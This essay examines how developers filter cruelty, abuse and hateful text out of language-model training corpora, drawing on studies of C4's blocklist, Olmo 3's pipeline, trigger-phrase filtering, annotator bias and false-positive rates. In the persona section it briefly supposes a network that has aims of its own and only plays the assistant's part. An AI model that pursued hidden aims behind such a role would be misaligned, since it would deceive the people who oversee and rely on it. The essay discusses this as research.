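# Removing undesired human behaviour from AI training data without state censorship

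## How training data shapes a model and where removal comes in

Training-data filtering means removing material from an AI language model's training text before the model learns from it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, most of it from the public web. That text covers medicine, law and cookery, but it also includes insults, frauds, propaganda and advice on how to get away with wrongdoing. Developers routinely remove spam and duplicate pages for technical reasons. People disagree about whether developers should also remove records of cruelty, prejudice and deceit, and about who should decide what to remove, partly because governments have their own interest in what chatbots tell people.

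The training corpus is the collection of text or images from which a model learns. Curation is deliberately choosing what a corpus contains, by selecting, removing, labelling, rewriting or adding documents. A filter is a curation procedure for deciding which documents or passages to remove.

### Predicting the next token

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Suppose the training data includes a forum thread in which a newcomer asks why a bicycle brake rubs, and the first reply begins "Did you even". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the next token is "read", the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "read". The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program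 then adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside the network) to make "read" slightly more probable in that context. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true or decent. Further down, the same reply may contain the words "turn the barrel", and the likely next word is "adjuster". Predicting that word requires knowledge of bicycles, while predicting "read" requires some grasp of how a forum's regulars sneer at beginners. The formula rewards both predictions in the same way, so a model that gets good at this task learns how people behave as well as facts about the subject they're discussing.

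The same holds for motives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what he is willing to do to a friend to get it. Anthropic, which published the essay, likens a pretrained model to an "incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". The comparison is fair as long as one remembers that predicting how a quarrel will continue takes a lot of knowledge of psychology.

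Pretraining, together with any later stages that still train on plain prediction, produces a base model. A base model has both knowledge and dispositions, which are what it tends to do. These dispositions depend heavily on the text it is given. It will continue a letter of condolence with sympathy and a flame war with abuse. Knowing how a swindle works is different from tending to swindle, but both come from text about swindles, so a filter that deletes such text affects both.

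Researchers are less sure how a base model, which can write in many voices, becomes a chatbot with a single voice. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues describe pretraining as learning to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and later training as selecting and refining one of them, the helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and sets out the hypothesis that an assistant takes its values from fragments of many such speakers. If so, some of those fragments may carry values that no developer chose. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. They describe one view in which the network is a neutral simulator running the assistant, and an opposing view in which the network has aims of its own and only plays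 the assistant's part. The closer the second view is to the truth, the less a developer can learn about a model's behaviour by reading its training data.

### From web crawl to chatbot

Developers rarely publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, released the data and code for every stage of developing Olmo 3, its family of language models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report how many web pages remained after each step of data preparation.

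| Step | Web pages left | What people had to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 252.6 billion | Which archive to use and where to stop |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion | Which sites to block, which language to keep, how long a page should be |
| Deduplication | 9.7 billion | How alike two pages must be to count as one |
| Final mix | 3.15 billion | Which topics and what kind of writing to favour |

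About one page in eighty reached the model. Large-scale removal is therefore a normal part of building a training corpus, and the argument over undesired behaviour is about the reasons for removing text.

Programs called crawlers copy pages from the web. The Olmo team started from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Some companies run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) describes one, ClaudeBot, that respects paywalls and passwords and, where appropriate, the instructions that sites post for crawlers. Publishers who block a crawler therefore affect what is in the corpus before any curator looks at it.

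The simplest filtering tool is a blocklist, which removes text that contains certain words or comes from certain web addresses. Olmo's first filter dropped spam and adult sites by address. Further rules dropped pages that were very short or very long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English. Of these rules, only the adult-site list is plainly about propriety, but keeping only English excludes far more human writing than any list of offensive words could.

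Other developers add classifiers, programs that have learned from labelled examples to sort text. A toxicity classifier scores how insulting, hateful or obscene a passage is. In the system card (a published safety description) for its model GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors. In its official summary for the later GPT-6 Astra, the company describes the model's public audio and video as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" by its staff. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model whose web data is in English and Chinese, describes a classifier that detects "policy-prohibited data", so whoever wrote the policy helps decide which web data the model learns from.

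Engineers do not always want this power. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a filtered web corpus from Google that many later models have used. The team that built it discarded every page containing any of about 400 words on a public blocklist, which employees of the picture agency Shutterstock had written to clean up search suggestions. Orr (2023) interviewed one of the team in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. The team was reluctant to impose its own idea of good web content, and none of its nine engineers was in charge of the data. Google would not let the team release its own exclusion list, and the company's lawyers had the final word on what the dataset could contain. Borrowing a list seemed to keep the team's opinions out, but it meant relying on judgements that Shutterstock employees had made for a different purpose.

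**Deduplication.** Much of the web is repeated, and training on the same page many times wastes compute and may cause the model to memorise it. Olmo's team first deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the pool, then near-copies, then repeated passages within the remaining text, such as headers and footers. Repetition also reflects how often people said something, so a deduplicated corpus no longer represents the web in its natural proportions, even though the moral stakes of this step seem low.

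**Quality scoring and mixing.** *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the standard pipeline and describes curators weighting the mixture towards sources such as Wikipedia and books. Olmo's team sorted pages into 24 topics and used a classifier to sort each topic into 20 grades of quality. They trained the classifier largely on question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, with ordinary web text as the contrast. They then chose the topic proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and seeing which did best on a set of tests. This favoured science, mathematics and software. Finally, they upsampled the best pages, that is, added or repeated them so that they made up more of the corpus. In one illustrative setting, the bottom 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. Each of these steps runs automatically but depends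 on examples or tests that people chose.

Sometimes the choice of what to remove is explicit. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to remove private information from a collection of PDF documents. They found that looking for names and employers was not enough, since a conference paper and a bank statement may contain the same ones. So they asked whether each type of document was meant for the public, and had human annotators work out which types were not.

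**Pretraining and midtraining.** Pretraining then runs on the finished corpus. Base-model training for the larger Olmo model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised processors, so changing a filter afterwards means a long and expensive rerun. Midtraining is a late part of base-model training that uses a smaller, more selective set of documents. Olmo's used 100 billion tokens, compared with nearly 6 trillion in pretraining, and included a good deal of synthetic text (text that other models generated) on mathematics, programming and step-by-step reasoning. Olmo's developers saved small but valuable sources for this stage because they would have been too small a share of the pretraining data to have much effect.

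**Post-training** then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and preferences between answers. People write or commission the examples, choose who compares the answers, and draft the guidelines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computation during use. This trend gives some support to the view that a model's conduct is also best handled in post-training, without changing the pretraining corpus.

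**Run time.** Once the model is in service, the developer can add hidden instructions to each conversation and screen inputs and outputs. People also call these screens filters, but they block requests or answers without changing the model.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare the three places where a developer can exert control. Changing the pretraining data takes the most money and skill but has the deepest effect, because a model cannot produce information missing from that data unless later training or the conversation supplies it. Changes in post-training last, but further training can undo them and clever prompts can get around them. Run-time controls are cheap, easy to alter and superficial. This ranking explains why filtering pretraining data appeals to anyone worried about a model that strangers can download and retrain, and why it appeals equally to a government that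 wants an event forgotten.

### The early case for choosing data deliberately

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made the best-known early argument for curating training data. It argued that even very large scrapes of the web don't represent everyone, contrary to the assumption of developers who were competing to build ever larger models on them. Internet access is uneven, harassment drives some people off the big platforms, and crawlers favour pages that many others link to. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, where a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American users were men and 64% were under thirty. The paper argued that such data over-represents dominant views, including racist and misogynistic ones, and that models trained on it amplify them.

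"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" objects both to leaving web text unfiltered and to filtering it carelessly. For GPT-3, OpenAI had trained a classifier to keep web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages Reddit users linked to. This reportedly removed gibberish, but nobody had measured what else it removed. The C4 blocklist consisted mostly of words about sex and, according to the paper, would probably weaken the influence of online spaces built by and for gay and transgender people. The paper recommends that developers instead choose what to include, budget for documentation from the outset and collect only as much text as they can document. Otherwise they incur what it calls documentation debt, in which a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

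Training datasets have instead grown. GPT-3's training data was 570 gigabytes, while Olmo 3's pool of web text was 36.5 terabytes after deduplication, about 64 times as large. Anyone can inspect Olmo's corpus, which partly meets the demand for documentation, but at that scale classifiers label the pages and people see only samples.

Another of their points holds up better today. They argued that writing a definition of bad conduct into a program is "necessarily political" when society still disagrees about that conduct. Their example was online sexual harassment, which men and women assess differently. Any fixed rule will fit some people's views better than others', and a developer who leaves things as they are also takes a side.

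Bender and colleagues could infer a model's behaviour fairly directly from its pretraining corpus because, when they wrote, people used GPT-3 much as pretraining had left it. Post-training and run-time controls now also shape behaviour, so that inference needs separate justification.

### Five premises

The following premises, each with its main objection, form the case for removing undesired behaviour from training data without state censorship.

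1. *Models acquire undesired behaviour from human text.* Post-training, or aims that arise in the course of training itself, may account for much of what an assistant does.
2. *Removing the text removes the behaviour.* A model may piece the behaviour together from what remains, and may lose the knowledge it needs to recognise cruelty or deceit in others.
3. *Someone can specify what to remove.* A definition exact enough for a program will take sides where people disagree, and will catch innocent text as well.
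4. *Someone other than the state can decide.* The likeliest candidates are a few large companies, which the public did not choose and which governments can press.
5. *The result is not itself censorship.* If censorship is the suppression of ideas by an authority, a company may be authority enough.

Training data can shape a model's behaviour without removal being the best way to change that behaviour. A disposition learned from a million scattered remarks has no single source to delete, and a developer might do better to add good examples or label the bad ones than to remove anything.

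The fourth premise can also hold when the fifth does not. A company that no government directs satisfies the fourth, but Ball and Hackemann still count it as misuse when a provider shapes a model to serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. They say that both states and model providers could misuse the techniques, because the techniques work equally well for any purpose. They also warn that a government could stretch a legal category such as "harmful content" to cover dissent, possibly in the name of national security. The third premise therefore matters a good deal, because a short, exact and public list of what to remove leaves a ministry or a firm much less room for abuse than a vague one.

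## What counts as undesired human behaviour in a text

Before developers can remove undesired behaviour from a corpus, they have to say which texts contain it. An insult posted under a stranger's photograph is itself bad behaviour, while a newspaper report of a stabbing only describes bad behaviour, even though it contains more violence. Someone who wants training data free of cruelty may have either kind of text in mind, and a filter that removes insults will leave most reports of stabbings in place.

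### Five possible targets

Proposals to filter training data aim at one or more of the following:

- **Dangerous instructions** would help a reader do serious harm. A working recipe for a poison is an example.
- **Abusive language** consists of insults, slurs, threats and obscenity, which a reader can recognise mainly from the wording.
- **Descriptions of bad conduct** report or depict cruelty, crime or deceit, whatever the writer thinks of it.
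- **Endorsements of bad conduct** approve of it, excuse it or urge it on others.
- **Disfavoured opinions** are views on contested matters that whoever controls the filter considers wrong or harmful.

Which text a developer should remove depends on what they want to change in the model. Developers remove dangerous instructions to take away knowledge, and remove abuse or endorsements of bad conduct to change how the model tends to behave. Descriptions of bad conduct mostly supply knowledge. A disfavoured opinion may do none of the harm that justifies the other removals, since its author may be polite, sincere and opposed to violence.

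Automated systems often confuse these targets. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four language models on the same texts under three separate criteria: offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and usable instructions. When judging wording, the models flagged too much, including jokes and quotations. They also had trouble distinguishing intent from instructions. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses violent intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1, one of the four, marked it unsafe on both criteria. When a text was unsafe on only one of these two criteria, the models judged both correctly between 6% and 53% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Today's best models may do better, but a filter that has to process billions of pages will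 usually run on a much smaller model.

### Use, mention and endorsement

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false posts. One of its examples answers the hateful post "Jews are born greedy" with a reply that begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". The reply attributes the post's words to other people and rejects them, but a filter based only on the words will treat the two posts alike.

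Quotation marks would help distinguish mention from use, but people often leave them out online. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of those to misinformation. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced such errors, so the models made them at least partly because they hadn't been told what to look for.

Depicting something is also different from endorsing it. This is often harder to judge, because a single sentence is often enough to show that a writer is mentioning a slur, while telling depiction from endorsement may take the whole book. A novelist can write a murderer's thoughts in the first person for three hundred pages without a quotation mark or a word of disapproval. Readers work out the novelist's own attitude from the plot, the genre and what happens to the characters, and sometimes they can't.

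### Six test documents

Suppose a crawler has collected the following imaginary documents:

1. A woman's testimony about her violent marriage, in which she quotes her husband's insults and explains how he tracked her phone.
2. A racist pamphlet from the 1920s, which a library has scanned for its digital archive.
3. A historian's article about that pamphlet, with long quotations.
4. A crime novel whose narrator poisons people and feels no remorse.
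5. A satirical column that proposes, with a straight face, to end homelessness by hunting the homeless.
6. A partisan essay, civil in tone, which argues that immigration lowers wages and that the government should cut it sharply.

The table gives a plausible verdict on whether each document falls under each target.

| Document | Dangerous instructions | Abusive language | Description of bad conduct | Endorsement of bad conduct | Disfavoured opinion |
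|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Only if a reader could copy the tracking method | Yes, in quotation | Yes | No | No |
| Racist pamphlet | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| History of the pamphlet | No | Yes, in quotation | Yes | No | Under some governments |
| Crime novel | Only if the poison would work | Yes, in dialogue | Yes | By the narrator | No |
| Satire | No | Little | Yes | On a literal reading | Perhaps |
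| Immigration essay | No | No | No | No | To its opponents |

A filter for descriptions of bad conduct does the most damage here, because it removes the testimony, the history, the novel and the satire, and may well keep the immigration essay and part of the pamphlet. A filter for abusive language removes the pamphlet, but also the testimony and the history, the two documents that expose such language. A filter for endorsement removes only the pamphlet if it works perfectly. If it treats what narrators and satirists say as sincere, it also removes the novel and the satire.

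The immigration essay is a useful check on the others. It contains no abuse, instructions or approval of cruelty, so a filter that removes it is removing an opinion, whatever the developer calls the category.

When a library puts a racist pamphlet online, it is only showing what the author wrote, and it probably says so in a notice on the page. If the same notice appears on thousands of the library's pages, deduplication of the kind that Olmo's developers used may delete the notice but keep the pamphlet. The model would then learn from the pamphlet without the context that told human readers how to take it.

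### Turning a definition into a filter

A developer can turn a definition into a working filter in at least four ways.

A word blocklist is exact and anyone can check it, but it can only target wording. It would remove the testimony, the pamphlet, the history and probably the novel, but it would miss a second racist pamphlet that avoided the listed words.

If the filter is a classifier, it learns what counts as undesired from labelled examples, so the questions put to the labellers matter. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments, annotators first said whether a comment referred to immigrants and then whether it portrayed them negatively, so a comment that merely mentioned immigrants passed. It is less clear whether the imaginary essay would pass, because some readers will take "immigration lowers wages" as a criticism of policy and others as a criticism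 of immigrants. The study's annotators split on at least one of the comments it gives as examples.

**Written rubrics.** A developer can instead give a language model a written policy and ask it to apply the policy to each document. To produce reference answers for their experiment, Zhang and colleagues made such a rubric unusually explicit. A model scored each text from 0 to 10 on several features, and a formula turned the scores into a verdict. For harmful intent, the formula used the strength of the harmful theme (*h*), the author's approval (*a*) and the author's neutrality or distance (*n*):

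flag the text if *h* > 3, *a* > 3 and *a* − *n* > 2.

The history of the pamphlet might score 9 for theme, 1 for approval and 9 for neutrality, and so pass. The pamphlet itself might score 9, 9 and 0, and be flagged. The satire might score 8, 8 and 0 if the model doesn't recognise it as satire, and so be wrongly flagged. Combining the scores can't correct that mistake, but an outsider can see from the separate scores which judgement was wrong.

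The amount of detail in a policy greatly affects how many posts a model flags. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and compared models that followed Bluesky's written policy with models that generalised from earlier decisions. They likened the first approach to civil law, which relies on codes, and the second to common law, which relies on precedents. Given only the names and short descriptions of the categories, models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged. Neither approach did clearly better, as the best model had an F1 score of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged posts that deserve it, with recall, the share of deserving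 posts that get flagged.

A written policy still leaves room for interpretation. Two models given the same full policy sometimes disagreed over whether a post was rude. The model that called it rude tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while the one that called it safe tended to cite the exceptions. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) found similar inconsistency among seven moderation systems given identical content. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, two of the systems treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence of the form "All [slur] are great people", while others gave more weight to the sentiment of the sentence. In effect, some systems were detecting abusive language and others hostility.

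**Trigger phrases.** Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, found a way to target views directly. The team, at the AI company Cohere, first trained a language model on 366 gigabytes of web text. They then wrote short statements of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, which they called trigger phrases, and added each phrase to an excerpt from the start of every document. The model calculated how likely the phrase was as a continuation. If *d* is the excerpt, *t* is a trigger phrase and *p*(*t* | *d*) is the probability that the model gives to the phrase after reading the excerpt, the rule is:

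remove the document if max over *t* of log *p*(*t* | *d*) > −4.0.

The logarithm is the prediction penalty from pretraining with its sign reversed, so a document is removed if the penalty for at least one phrase is below 4. The idea is that a white supremacist tract makes a white supremacist sentence easy to predict, even if the tract contains no blocklisted words.

The four phrases were "Black people are inferior to white people", "Social justice warriors hate the white race", "Antifa is anti-American" (antifa is a loose anti-fascist movement) and "Working class citizens are getting their jobs taken away by illegal immigrants". The first is racist. The last is a claim about the labour market that many voters and politicians make. It nearly summarises the imaginary essay on immigration, so the method would probably remove that essay. It might also remove an essay arguing the opposite, because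 a rebuttal usually states the claim it rebuts.

Eleven of the team's colleagues checked the results by hand and judged 9.43% of the pages marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of the pages marked for keeping. Pages marked for removal were therefore about 14 times as likely to be harmful, but 83% of them were harmless, and a further 6% discussed or opposed hateful views. The pages that the antifa phrase removed had little in common except that people argued about politics on or around them. They included the site of a group of self-described constitutional conservatives, a post that compared taking morals from religion to taking food from the trash, and the rules of a comments section that asked people to be civil.

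In the final version, the cut-off removed 3.7% of the corpus in addition to what a blocklist had removed. Ngo and colleagues then trained small models on the different versions and scored their worst outputs for toxicity from 0 to 1, using Google's toxicity classifier, Perspective API. The score was 0.93 without filtering, 0.88 with the blocklist alone and 0.78 with the trigger phrases as well. The immigration phrase alone brought it to 0.77. The filter therefore made the models' worst outputs less toxic, even though most of the pages it removed were harmless. It is harder to tell which removed pages were responsible, because the filter may have worked partly by reducing the amount of angry political talk in general.

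Trigger phrases have a clear advantage over a classifier because anyone can read four sentences and see what the developer meant to remove. Foreseeing what the phrases will remove in practice is much harder. Ngo and colleagues also warned that malicious users could write phrases to remove their opponents' speech.

### A taxonomy based on intent

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to design labels that separate discussing harm from promoting it. They label each web page safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-inflicted harm. A safe page has nothing to do with the harm. A topical page discusses it neutrally or critically, as a news report or a guide to suicide prevention does. A toxic page promotes the harm or helps people commit it. A curator can then remove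 the toxic pages and keep the topical ones, so the testimony and the history should survive.

The scheme was applied to three million pages from three web corpora. In C4, which Google filtered with a borrowed blocklist, 2.1% of pages were toxic and 6.8% were topical, so a filter that couldn't tell the two apart would delete about three harmless discussions for every toxic page. In raw Common Crawl, 4.1% of pages were toxic and 3.4% were topical.

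GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the pages using a long prompt. On 491 pages that two experts had also labelled, its precision for toxic pages was 0.87 and its recall was 0.79, which gives an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for Perspective API. Running GPT-4o on trillions of tokens would cost too much, so the team used its labels to train HarmFormer, a smaller classifier that reads the first part of a page and assigns all five labels.

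| Toxic pages, by harm | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activity | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Ideological harm | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| All harms together | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The overall F1 of 0.85 overstates HarmFormer's performance. The test pages were labelled using the GPT-4o prompt, so the score measures how closely HarmFormer reproduces those labels, including the mistaken ones. HarmFormer also performs worst on hate and violence, the category to which the pamphlet and its history belong. Most of its false alarms were pages that only reported a hateful statement or a violent incident. The taxonomy provides for such pages, but the classifier often mislabels them.

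Ideological harm poses a different problem, because someone has to decide which ideologies are harmful, and that brings disfavoured opinions back into what counts as undesired behaviour. The category covers health disinformation and political radicalisation. One of the examples of toxic content that Mendu and colleagues give is a Reddit thread whose URL begins with a profane question about why conservatives are the way they are. Such a thread may be rude and unfair, but it's closer to a partisan quarrel than to disinformation.

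The same study offers some support for treating discussion and promotion differently. The team gave base models the beginnings of web passages to continue. The models produced toxic text 76% of the time after a toxic beginning, which praised a harm, but only 12% of the time after a topical beginning, which discussed one. The figure after a safe beginning was 10%. These tests measured how models respond to text in a prompt, and training on such text could have a different effect.

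### Who decides what is toxic

All these methods rely on people's judgements, either as labels or to test the results, and those judgements depend on who makes them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and asked about their politics and beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts with anti-Black content as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 (where 0 is no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). More conservative raters also tended to rate these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative raters were more likely to find racism in posts written in African American English.

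Such differences can end up in the software. Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs somewhat better than those of people with fewer, although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Developers who filter a corpus with such a tool adopt its raters' opinions without knowing them.

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, conservatives applied the label "hate speech" more often than others did, although the ratings of anti-Black posts might suggest the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of posts attacked different people. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently helped to explain polarised ratings of toxicity.

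People may judge posts about their own group more or less strictly than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from group members and outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A filter trained on outsiders' labels could therefore leave in text that some groups find hurtful and remove text that others find harmless.

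Most datasets make these differences impossible to trace. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half include no information about who the annotators were, and only three include their political leanings. Many settle disagreements by majority vote. The survey says a single answer makes sense if the guidelines set out one interpretation for annotators to apply, but not if the aim was to record how different people react. A majority vote produces a single label in both cases, so a developer who downloads the dataset may not be able to tell which approach was used.

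### Whether an agreed core exists

A curator could reply that people agree about some texts even if they disagree about others, and that it's enough to remove the clear cases. Surveys about social media offer a good deal of support for this. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called for a group of people to be punished and described them as "filthy animals". Support for some kind of intervention was widespread, and it hardly mattered whether the post attacked people for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, found that American Democrats and Republicans largely agree on which hate speech a platform should censor, but wrongly believe that they disagree.

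Theocharis and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme post, based on an example from the rules of the platform X, so their study shows that a core of agreement exists but not how far it extends. Even for this post, support for moderation was lower in the United States than elsewhere, and within most countries people on the right were less willing to remove the post or suspend its author.

People agree much less about removing falsehoods than about removing abuse. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, the probability that an American Democrat wanted a platform to remove a false headline was 0.69, compared with 0.34 for a Republican. Republicans were also more than twice as likely as Democrats to see the removal as censorship. Because the headlines were false, better fact-checking alone would not close the gap.

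High agreement figures can also mislead. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, annotators gave the same answer on hate speech 91% of the time, but most posts plainly contained none, so much of the agreement was about posts that no filter would remove. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.32.

People seem to agree most about dangerous instructions. Zhang and colleagues had five language researchers label 200 texts, chosen to include many difficult cases. Pairs of researchers agreed 83% of the time on whether a text contained usable instructions, 71% on harmful intent and 70% on offensive wording. This suggests that people do agree, but only on a narrow range of content, which covers usable instructions for serious harm and explicit calls to hurt people for what they are. The study gives little support to a filter for misinformation,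 ideological harm or negative portrayals of a group.

Agreeing on a label also doesn't settle what to do with the text. The people in these surveys were judging live posts, which can frighten or humiliate whoever they attack. A document in a training corpus has no such audience, and its effect depends on what the model learns from it. Nearly everyone would call the 1920s pamphlet hateful, including the historian who wants a model to recognise its arguments when they reappear in politer language.

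## What filters delete besides their target

Even if everyone agreed on which texts to remove, a filter would miss some of them and delete other documents by mistake. When the target is rare, these false positives can easily outnumber the correct deletions.

### Rare targets

Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, of which 50,000 (0.5%) are targets. A filter that catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else deletes 45,000 targets and 199,000 other documents, so only about 18% of its deletions are correct.

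In general, let *b* be the share of documents that are targets, *r* the filter's recall (0.9 in the example) and *f* the share of other documents that it wrongly flags. Its precision, the share of deletions that are correct, is:

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A filter's precision, the share of its deletions that are correct, depends partly on how common its target is. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, GPT-4o labelled 4.1% of Common Crawl pages toxic in some way, but only 0.2% toxic for hate and violence. If a filter had the same recall and the same rate of wrong flags for both targets, and about 66% of its deletions were correct for the first, only about 8% would be correct for the second. A test can therefore overstate precision if harmful pages are more common in the test data than on the open web. Most of the safe pages were left out of the data used to train and test the HarmFormer classifier,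 so its precision on the open web is probably lower than the measured 0.88.

The filter in the example still cuts targets from 0.5% of the corpus to about 0.05%, and it removes only 2% of the harmless documents. Developers who already discard 79 of every 80 crawled pages would hardly notice that loss if it were spread evenly across all kinds of text.

### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers score each document, and the developer chooses the threshold above which documents are deleted. With a higher threshold, the filter deletes fewer harmless documents but misses more of its targets. The table gives invented but plausible figures for the same corpus.

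| Threshold | Recall | Others wrongly flagged | Targets deleted | Others deleted | Correct deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | 49,000 | 995,000 | 5% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 45,000 | 199,000 | 18% |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 25,000 | 9,950 | 72% |

Real classifiers show the same trade-off. *DETER* (2026) describes a method for suppressing a model's knowledge of a subject during pretraining and tests it on medicine. At the threshold its developers chose, 94% of the documents the classifier selected were medical, but it found only 51% of the medical documents. They prioritised precision because their method trains the model against every selected document, so a wrong selection does more damage than a wrong deletion would.

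The right threshold for deleting a document depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong deletion does harm *w* and a missed target does harm *m*, the developer should delete a document when the probability that it is a target exceeds *w* / (*w* + *m*). A developer who thinks a missed target is 20 times as bad as a wrong deletion should delete any document with more than about a 5% chance of being a target.

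*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. The team deliberately erred towards deleting too much. Their blocklist flagged any document that contained at least two of its 6,178 technical terms. In tests, it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets, depending on the test set. On its own, the blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, or about 34.5 million documents.

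For some of their models, the team had a classifier recheck what the blocklist had flagged. This two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the midtraining documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, choosing the lower threshold would mean considering one missed target as bad as about 94 wrong deletions. The team instead settled on a value that removed about 5% of the data.

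O'Brien and colleagues printed a few randomly chosen documents that the filter had deleted at the lower threshold. These documents include a news report on oil prices that mentions the Omicron variant of Covid, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. The team acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. Losing a basketball article is acceptable if it helps withhold knowledge about weapons. False positives are harder to justify in a filter for abusive language, since they may include testimony by victims of abuse.

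### What the C4 word list removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) gave the first detailed account of what a pretraining filter had deleted. They compared versions of C4 made with and without the borrowed blocklist of "bad" words. The blocklist removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The deleted documents were, on average, more than three times as long as those that remained. A rule that deletes a whole page for a single listed word removes long pages more often, because they are more likely to contain one.

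The team then sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics.

Words for sexual orientations were the most likely of all identity words to appear in deleted pages. The team read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the deletions in this small sample were correct by the list's own standard, but an error rate of about a third for the "gay" documents is high.

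The differences between dialects were larger. A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and census data estimated each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the filtered corpus. A model built from tweets may misjudge the dialect of web pages, and the removal rates don't show how many of the deleted pages in each dialect were pornographic or abusive. But measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold gap between African American and White-aligned English.

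The C4 engineer Orr interviewed called the loss of text about marginalised groups "somewhat expected but not intended", and the blocklist "the best bad option". The team lacked the time and staff to curate pages by hand. The filter also missed some of its targets. According to Orr, the Washington Post found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika", a blocklisted word, in the finished corpus. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data at all, partly because people can be hateful without using any listed word.

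### Minority dialects and toxicity classifiers

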